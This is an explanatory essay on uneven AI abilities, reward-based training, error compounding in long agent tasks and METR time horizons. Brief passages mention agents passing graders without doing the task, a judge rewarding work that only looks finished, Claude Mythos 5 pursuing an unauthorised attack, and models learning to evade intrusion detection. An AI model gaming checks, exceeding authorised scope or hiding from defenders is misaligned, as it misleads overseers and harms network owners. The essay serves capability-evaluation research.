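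These results don't show that jaggedness caused the failures. A model with perfectly even abilities could also fail long tasks if small errors added up. A better test would compare models with similar average ability but different values of J on the same long tasks, and record when each needed help. Researchers could then supply only the ability the jagged model lacked. If it finished the task with that help, its uneven profile was probably the obstacle.

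Even then, the help might not have to come from a person. Prunty and colleagues point out that software can track background events for a model that can't. *On Jaggedness* (2026), an essay that treats a job as a chain of tasks, argues that people will also redesign jobs around what AI does well. A high J may therefore mean a model depends on a good scaffold, which is much less reassuring than depending on a human.

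The rising-floor hypothesis concerns a model's floor, the general level below which its performance rarely falls. Morris and colleagues argue that complex attacks combine reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge, so a rise in this floor may be an early sign that a model can carry them out. They give no formula for the floor. The lowest z′ in a profile is an obvious candidate, but one badly chosen test could determine it.

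To support the hypothesis, researchers would have to show that the floor rises across successive models before success on long tasks does. The floor would also have to predict this success better than the model's release date, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations on twelve tests and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. A factor like this makes it hard to tell whether the floor, the average or the peak predicts success on long tasks.

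Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the share explained by one factor fell from 92% to 64% when models specialised in reasoning arrived. The lower figure rests on four models, so Zhu's larger and newer sample deserves more weight. Neither result means that models are becoming less uneven, because if every new model gained the same amount on every test, one factor would explain all the variation in scores but J would never change.

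*On Jaggedness* takes nearly the opposite view and calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator, because by the time a very jagged model matches people at its worst task, it will be far ahead of them at most others, possibly including the dangerous ones. The August 2026 profiles give this objection some support. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far better at planning than the other five models, but its lowest score, for tracking things out of sight, was almost exactly average, so someone who tracked only the lowest score would have missed the improvement in planning.

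## Why training produces uneven abilities

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then train it to hold a conversation, follow instructions, write programs and solve problems. Neither stage develops every ability equally. Researchers have attributed the unevenness to gaps in the text, rewards that cover only some skills, limits on how much information a model can use at once, and weak visual perception.

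### Gaps in the training text

If the supply of text is the cause, models should do well on subjects that people write about often and badly on rare or new ones. In an old example from The Yale Review, GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The earlier problems were probably in its training data, so its high score came partly from memory.

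Models can fail even in subjects that are common in their training text, such as school arithmetic. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and all the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse. This may be because the training text contained too few problems with irrelevant details.

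Gans puts this explanation in mathematical terms, with the supports of the bridge standing for things an AI model has learned. The full version places them at random, averaging λ supports per unit of distance, so the average gap is 1/λ. A random question is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one, so the average gap around a question is 2/λ. The expected squared error is a sixth of that, or 1/(3λ).

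Gans's idealised model has the same density of supports everywhere, so some unevenness would remain in it even if the training text covered every subject equally well.

### Rewards that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as a passed test or a correct answer. Andrej Karpathy called training on such rewards the "de facto new major stage" of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) names mathematics and code as the typical subjects, because a program can label their answers right or wrong by fixed rules.

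*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. In one round, for example, the model might have to write a function that finds the second-largest distinct number in a list. The developer supplies several tests, one of which uses the list 5, 5, 3, where the correct answer is 3.

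The model writes eight attempts. Six of them sort the list and take the second number from the top, which gives 5. The other two remove repeated numbers first and pass every test. A program runs all eight, gives a reward of 1 to the two that passed and 0 to the rest, and compares each reward with the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. The training software then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successful attempts and less likely to produce the text of the failed ones, without anyone having to read the code. It limits the size of each change so that one exercise can't alter the model too much.

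If all eight attempts had failed, or all eight had passed, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the exercise. This kind of training therefore works best on problems a model can already solve some of the time. It also depends on good tests. If no test had repeated the largest number, all eight attempts would have passed and training would not have corrected the mistake.

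### Delayed and disputed results

The method gives every word in an attempt the same advantage. This works reasonably well for a short function, because over many attempts the good lines appear more often in programs that pass. But an attempt at a long task may contain thousands of actions, and one early mistake can spoil the result. Training then makes the many good actions less likely, along with the bad one.

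Each attempt also takes more time and resources when its result is delayed. Toner gives the example of business strategy, where it may take years to find out what worked. A computer can test eight short programs in seconds, but testing eight five-year strategies would take eight companies and five years. Even then, luck or a change in the market might explain which did best.

For tasks where people disagree about the result, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Suppose it accepts 70% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. The difference in average reward between good and bad answers is then 0.4, compared with 1 for a perfect reward model, and training reinforces some of the bad answers. More attempts average out random errors but not consistent ones. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted nearly three times as many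 of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did. A model trained with such a judge could get better at making work look finished.

Yang and colleagues describe one partial remedy, Math-Shepherd, which scores a step in a mathematical argument by having a model finish the problem several times from that point. If six of eight attempts that start just before a step reach the right answer, but only one of eight that start just after it does, the step was probably a mistake. This method requires a known answer and a way to return to the same point. Algebra problems offer both, but a negotiation can't be returned to an earlier point once an email has been sent.

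### Whether skills spread beyond the checked tasks

If verifiable rewards cause unevenness, training on them should improve skills that a computer can check more than other skills. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), using a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They used the same training method and number of prompts (5,000) each time, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. They also included General-Reasoner, which other researchers had trained from the same base on about 46 times as many checkable questions. The table gives average scores in percent.

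| Training | Mathematics and science | Code | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39 | 51 | 15 |
| Mathematics, automatic checker | 45 | 72 | 47 |
| General-Reasoner | 47 | 73 | 48 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 45 | 69 | 50 |
| Conversation, reward model | 46 | 69 | 70 |

Training on automatically checked mathematics problems raised the coding score by 21 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also tripled the conversation score, which then stopped rising. General-Reasoner did no better in conversation although it was trained on far more questions, so adding similar checkable problems probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

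The last row complicates this explanation. The model trained on conversation did about as well at mathematics as the model trained on mathematics, even though its training used no reference answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may reflect some of what makes an answer correct. Verifiable rewards can therefore leave a gap between skills, but a broader reward can close much of it without sacrificing the other skills.

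The results were similar with a model twice the size. AI judges scored the conversations, and a second judge gave lower scores but ranked the models in the same order. The experiment tested only single answers, so it doesn't show whether skills spread as well to long tasks, where the training signal is poorest.

A model's improvement in an area of mathematics doesn't depend only on how much it practices that area. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes training a model to find examples that disprove false statements, with a program checking each example. Real analysis, the theory behind calculus, made up only 6.7% of the training problems but had the largest relative gain, from 0.23 to 0.46.

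### Context and vision

A model can use only the information it has access to. Toner points out that a software project is already text, so a user can give it to a model. By contrast, her colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University has to use several awkward websites, notice when guidance is out of date and know whom to ask for an exception. If access to information is the obstacle, models should do worse when a task depends on information that is scattered or unwritten.

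The game-like puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 provide some evidence for this, since scores rose sharply when the scaffold stopped discarding the model's earlier reasoning. But that improvement required no new training, so the model already had the ability and the scaffold was preventing its use. The best agents can also run a simulated business for a year without their performance declining, which makes limited memory a weaker explanation than it was in 2024.

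In the tests of easy questions, errors clustered on pictures and extra reasoning did little to prevent them, as expected if visual perception is the weakness. The tests don't show why perception lagged, and newer models have already improved a great deal. Weak vision probably matters less for hacking than for design work, because much of hacking is done through text commands.

### Attempts at a general explanation

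Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as a limited budget of changes to a model. Each training step improves some abilities more than others, and the share that ability i receives is

Eᵢ = |∇Cᵢ · g| / Σⱼ |∇Cⱼ · g|

Cᵢ is a score for the ability, and ∇Cᵢ is the direction of change to the model that would raise that score fastest. The gradient, g, sets the direction of the training step. An ability gets a large share of the improvement if the step happens to point in nearly the same direction as ∇Cᵢ, and none if the two are at right angles.

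Shu and Wei argue that abilities must grow unevenly if a few keep receiving most of the training budget. Suppose a training objective gives short-range prediction full weight and long-range planning a weight of 0.01. An ability that depends only on the planning part would improve about a hundred times more slowly than at full weight.

The central proof has a gap, because a unit of budget can produce more improvement at some points in training than at others. If one ability receives one unit when each unit adds 3 points to a score, and another receives three units when each adds 1 point, both gain 3 points despite the uneven budget. Concentrated training may well cause jaggedness, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

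The paper's only example is a simple linear model with two abilities, but its theory makes predictions that researchers could test on real models. One is that how concentrated the budget is early in training should predict later unevenness better than the model's size does. Another is that adding an objective for a neglected ability should revive it. Yin and colleagues' conversation training fits the second prediction, but they didn't measure the budget. Their model also improved at mathematics, which Shu and Wei would attribute to an overlap between conversation and mathematics. Unless researchers measure the overlap beforehand, almost any result can fit the theory.

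Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained very small neural networks on a game with known rules. Each round shows a board with numbers in five slots. A high total in slot 1 turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds for the next board, and the network has to predict those odds. The network needs the total in slot 1 and the position of the switch, but never the totals in the other four slots.

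Tsiokos used a simple classifier to test which totals it could read from a network's internal state. Training raised the classifier's accuracy on slot 1 from 26–37% to 97–98%, while its accuracy on the other slots fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In another version of the game, where any slot might matter, the classifier could read all five totals after training. In both versions, the networks had developed the parts of the calculation that their task required.

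They were still unreliable on that task. Their average error was less than a thirtieth of the pass mark, but on some specially constructed sequences the odds they gave were about as wrong as if they had the switch in the wrong position. In a later experiment, over 90% of the boards that networks misread had slot 1 totals close to a cutoff between low, middling and high. Training on more boards at the cutoffs did not reliably fix this, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation.

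Further training could also destroy an ability. Tsiokos began with networks that calculated the totals perfectly on all 1,555 test sequences, then trained them only to predict the odds. After one update with the standard settings, they got between 5 and 518 of the sequences right. Smaller updates did much less damage, and there was none when the new training could not change the part of the network that calculated the totals.

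These experiments show that a network can develop uneven abilities even when its designer controls all the data and knows every rule. Large language models may develop them for different reasons. The networks in the experiments had about 40,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes, while GPT-3 already had 175 billion. Tsiokos also ran each condition only three times and could not explain some of the failures.

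### Which hacking skills are easy to check

Some hacking skills are very well suited to training with verifiable rewards. A capture-the-flag challenge hides a piece of text that a model can obtain only by exploiting a flaw, so a program can grade the attempt by checking whether the model submitted that text. A claimed software flaw is also fairly easy to confirm by testing whether the demonstration works on a copy of the software. A developer can run thousands of such exercises without having a security expert judge them.

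Staying unnoticed is harder to check, because a defender may see an intruder and say nothing, or discover the intrusion months later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not score this skill in its early test networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, notes that the model faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. Evaluators can test evasion separately, as the security company Irregular does in one group of short challenges in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But a model trained against one set of detection software might learn to avoid only that software, and a person could still notice something odd.

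Judging what is in scope is harder still. Professional testers have permission to attack some systems and not others, and the limits may depend on a contract or on what the client meant. A program can check whether an agent touched a forbidden address, but not whether it should have stopped to ask. In October 2026, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack. If training rewards only the captured text, an agent that gets it by overstepping its permission receives the same reward as one that gets it while staying in scope.

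AI models may become skilled at hacking without being trained on hacking exercises. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, after testing GPT-5.5, described the rise in cyber skill as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) also reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks.

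The pace of improvement fits this view. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks. Similar rates don't prove a common cause, since companies could have trained both skills heavily at the same time. The account of Mythos Preview's training is more direct evidence, though it concerns a single model.

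If AISI is right, leaving hacking out of the training data would not keep a model from learning to hack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* similarly concludes that cyber risk may rise even when nobody optimises a model for attacks. Skills that have little to do with ordinary programming, such as staying hidden, could still develop more slowly.

### Will the gaps last?

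Toner argued in October 2025 that AI may stay uneven even as it improves, because some tasks are hard to check, need context that is hard to supply, involve opponents or require physical work. A scientist who asks a model for help has no reason to deceive it, but a military system or a public website faces people who want it to fail. Some research also depends on hands-on tinkering, as when a chemist builds a part, finds that it doesn't fit and makes another. Toner argued only that AI would learn to do these things at different times, not that it could never do them.

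Toner also describes the opposing view, that more computing power and better training will fill the gaps. In one version, AI that can do AI research will be able to fix its own remaining weaknesses. Another version is based on the trend from older models. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, then projected the trend forward to an automated researcher.

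Several results from 2026 support the view that gaps close. The jaggedness index fell between two Gemini models in Google DeepMind's small example, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed almost none of its predecessor's weakness on pictures. In Irregular's test of complete attack workflows, which require planning and recovery from failed steps, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. A newer version of Mythos Preview also completed an AISI test network that the version from a few weeks earlier could not. Toner's example of models that couldn't count crossing lines dates from late 2024, so it would be a poor basis for predicting what models can do now.

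The best evidence for Toner's view comes from work with no automatic check. Agents that handled all the engineering for two research papers in 2026 still failed to produce results that experts would accept, and agents running real businesses found few customers. Yin and colleagues also found that conversation scores stalled until they changed the reward. The Yale Review argues that strange failures have persisted as models have improved, and quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His remark is a judgement from autumn 2025, so the experiments deserve more weight.

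Toner is probably right that some unevenness will last, but the record of 2026 makes it risky to assume that any particular weakness will. There is also better evidence for broader training than for scale alone. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, General-Reasoner's much larger set of checkable questions did little to improve conversation, while a different reward improved it a great deal. The gaps most likely to last are therefore those for which nobody can build a good reward.

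Training may begin to reward models for staying unnoticed. In April 2026, AISI said it planned test networks with active monitoring and a real-time response to attacks. Evaluators can measure how well a model hides if the network records every alert, and a developer could use the same record as a training reward.

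## How small errors add up over a long task

In the simplest model of a long task, a single uncorrected mistake spoils the result. Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with chance p, its per-step success rate. If it can't repair mistakes, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, it finishes the task with chance

pⁿ = p × p × … × p (n times)

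On a 32-step task, an agent with a per-step success rate of 95% finishes about 19% of the time. At 99% it finishes about 72% of the time, and at 99.9% about 97%. A test of single steps would show little difference between these agents.

The formula also works in reverse. To find the longest task that an agent finishes at a chosen success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

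n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Per-step success rate | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Longest task finished at least 50% of the time | Longest task finished at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 13 steps | 4 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 68 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 85% | 138 steps | 44 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 692 steps | 223 steps |

When p is close to 1, the length in the third column is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point to a test score but doubles the length of task the agent can do. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slow while the length of task that models can finish is growing quickly.

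### Repairing mistakes

Agents can sometimes fix their mistakes. If an agent repairs a failed step with chance r before the mistake does any damage, its effective per-step success rate is

p + (1 − p)r

If an agent succeeds at 95% of its steps and repairs 80% of its failures, its failure rate falls from 5% to 1%, the same as if it had made a fifth as many mistakes. With an effective success rate of 99% per step, its chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 19% to 72%.

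To repair a mistake, the agent has to notice it and know how to fix it. An agent that notices half its mistakes and fixes 90% of those repairs only 45% of its mistakes overall (r = 45%), and it finishes all 32 steps 41% of the time.

Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose the agent that repairs 80% of its failures also "corrects" 2% of the steps it had got right. Its effective success rate per step falls from 99% to 97.1%, and its chance of finishing the task falls from 72% to 39%. Some mistakes cannot be undone, such as a command that has already alerted a defender.

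### A half-life for AI agents

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) therefore measures a task by how long a human expert would take, and assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. This is the basic formula with very short steps. If the failure rate is λ per minute, the chance of finishing a task of t minutes is

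S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), where h = ln(2)/λ

Ord calls h the agent's half-life, as with radioactive decay. It is the same as the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. For 80%,

t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32h

By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

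Ord compared these predictions with METR's results on software tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. For the best systems of late 2025, the ratio was about 0.2. A constant failure rate would give a ratio of 0.32, so these models were less reliable on short tasks than a constant rate would imply.

Human results fitted the model less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which under the model would imply about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. They may have been better at correcting earlier mistakes, but Ord points out that the results combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

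In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change:

S(t) = e^(−(t/c)^k)

Here c sets the time scale, and k sets how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

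The choice of curve matters most when a job needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, a constant rate gives a 99% horizon of about 1.7 minutes, while a k of 0.6 gives about 6 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the new one and predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody really knows these horizons.

The new curve doesn't prove that the failure rate falls within a task either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on hard tasks and five hours on easy ones, and half the tasks of any length are hard. It will finish 56% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. With a single constant rate, 56% at one hour would mean 31% at two hours.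 The agent appears to become more reliable as it works because nearly all the two-hour tasks it finishes are easy ones.

### Recording where mistakes happen

Researchers can avoid this problem by recording each step instead of only the final result. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

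They first tested two families of open-weight models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, without letting them reason in writing. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. That implies an average accuracy of at most about 95% per turn, so its accuracy must have fallen after the first turn. The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, but most errors came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

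To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone lowered accuracy. Wrong answers in the history lowered it further. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history made them less accurate too.

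Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a conversation full of mistakes is another mistake. Self-conditioning would make no difference in the basic formula, where the first mistake ends the attempt. It matters for agents that could otherwise recover, because each mistake makes the next one more likely.

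Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering removed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. In this version of the task, a model received many words at once and reported only the final total. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. This table shows the longest lists that four reasoning models from 2025 could add up with at least 80% accuracy, and the error rate per step this implies if every step is equally reliable.

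| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

Simpler remedies worked less well. When the researchers told models to recheck the total on every turn, Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

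Deleting older turns from the history helped considerably, but only because the task, unlike a network attack, never required anything except the latest total.

Self-conditioning probably affects more realistic work too. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs from three agent tests by hand and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. However, it is often unclear which step of a realistic task went wrong first.

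### What experiments in 2026 added

*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar effect in seven open-weight models answering multiple-choice science questions. When the conversation already contained wrong answers, more than 75% of the models' own wrong choices repeated one of them. This happened even though the researchers had picked the earlier answers at random, so they were not necessarily mistakes the models would have made.

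*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested which parts of a repetitive job fail. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write the next number in sequence, add two integers and say whether the record's code had appeared before.

Over 20 runs, the model never miscounted the records, but its error rate at recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. Part of this rise came from the test design, because codes from 150 or more records earlier could reappear only late in a run. But the model also reported new codes as repeats more often, once in the first halves of the runs and 39 times in the second halves. Adding irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in all 20 runs but had little effect on the addition. A single per-step success rate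 would not show these differences.

Serval also tested recovery by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When every later message included the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it, usually after one step. In the recovery formula, r was close to 0 without help and close to 1 with it. However, the correct count came from software that already had the answer. A scaffold can easily count records, but it may not be able to check whether an agent's assumption about a network is true.

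Zhao's experiments show that reasoning doesn't keep the per-step success rate constant. Qwen3-8B, this time with reasoning, worked through chains of 24 or 48 calculations in which each result fed into the next. The first 24 calculations were the same in both chains. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48.

A second reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, dropped more, by 31.5 percentage points between tasks of 48 and 96 steps. The longer list of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B, although it added only 144 tokens, and for about half of the drop in gpt-oss-20b.

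These results mean that a success rate measured on short tasks may be too high to use in the formula for long ones. They also weaken one of Zhao's own findings. Zhao used repeated runs in METR's data to separate differences between tasks from changes within them, and found no sign that failure rates fall during a task. For several leading models, the rates seemed to rise. But that analysis assumes the first part of a long task is as easy as the same work on its own, which was not true in the experiments.

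Zhao also found that when Qwen3-8B received the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct halfway result, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. Splitting a long task into parts may therefore help, as long as the result of each part can be checked before the next begins.

Serval and Zhao used small models, but much stronger ones also struggle with longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) tests models on writing code for 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as they did on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined much less in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, so the scaffold also affected how quickly performance fell.

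### One success or every success

People often give an agent more than one attempt at a task. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, and the chance that all of them succeed is qᵏ.

If each of ten independent attempts has a 30% chance of success, at least one succeeds about 97% of the time, while all ten succeed about six times in a million.

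An attacker who needs only one success and has a 1% chance per attempt would have a 95% chance of succeeding within 299 independent attempts. A business that wants a 90% chance of getting all ten supplier payments right needs an agent that gets each payment right about 99% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* similarly notes that a 90% success rate may be fine for a programming assistant whose work a person reviews, but not for an agent that acts alone.

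Repeating a whole task is also an inefficient way to deal with mistakes. The agent with a 95% per-step success rate has about an 88% chance of finishing a 32-step task at least once in ten full attempts. If it could instead retry each failed step once, it would have a 92% chance of finishing in a single attempt, and the retries would add only about 5% to the work of one full attempt. To do this, the agent has to know which steps failed.

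### When attempts fail together

Ten attempts at the same task are rarely independent. The task may require something the model can't do, or the model may make the same wrong assumption each time. The table shows three ways an agent could average a 30% success rate per attempt.

| Success rate on individual tasks | Any-try success over ten attempts | Every-try success over ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
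| 30% on every task | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 60% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 0.3% |
| 100% on 30% of tasks, 0% on the rest | 30% | 30% |

As success depends more on the task, repetition helps less and the agent looks more consistent. In the last row, the second attempt always has the same result as the first.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5 agent do the same office and web tasks ten times each. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%. In a separate set of runs, it succeeded on 57.6% of single attempts. At that rate, if attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, it would have succeeded at least once on over 99.9% of the tasks and all ten times on about 0.4%.

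The same pattern appeared in earlier results. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the τ-bench customer service test introduced the every-try measure in 2024. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and on all eight attempts 25% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded on all eight only about 2% of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's data. When a model attempted the same software task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if attempts were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a person.

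Randomness in how models choose their words explains only part of the remaining inconsistency. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it from three smaller agents, two became more consistent and one became less consistent. Clearer instructions helped more reliably, raising the share of tasks the GPT-5 agent completed in all three runs from 45% to 58%. When a simulated user also explained what had gone wrong and let the agent try again, the share rose to 63%.

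How much correlated failures limit an attacker depends on whether they need a particular target. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of breaking into half of all networks and no chance against the rest, as in the middle row of the table. An attacker who wants to get into one particular network has at most a 50% chance of success, however many times the agent tries. An attacker who doesn't care which network they get into can try ten different ones once each, with a 97% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. That figure assumes the ten networks are unrelated, and it would be lower if they all used the same software or defences.

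## Measuring the length of task a model can finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses an AI model's ability in units of human working time. Most people have some idea of what a colleague can do in an hour, so this is easier to understand than a score of 70% on a programming test whose questions they haven't seen.

### From human times to a horizon

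METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes human professionals. METR pays people in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses estimates instead.

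METR then runs an agent on the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes because agents sometimes meet the program's criteria without doing the task.

The next step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the task's length, t. METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to

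p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR picks the values of h and β that best match the agent's results. If t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If an agent's 50% horizon is two hours, its 80% horizon is 60 minutes when β is 2 and 30 minutes when β is 1.

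A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. It is often misread as the time the agent spends working, but agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

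METR doesn't count repetition as length either, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### Results for software tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of several older models. The table shows some of the results and a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

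| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' results by up to 20%, so the time horizons for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be a little high.

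From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. On the enlarged suite, it doubled every 131 days when measured from 2023, and every 89 days when measured from 2024.

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra wrote in March that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

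METR's newest results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new test suite includes much longer tasks than the old one, but most of its figures for how long the tasks take people are estimates.

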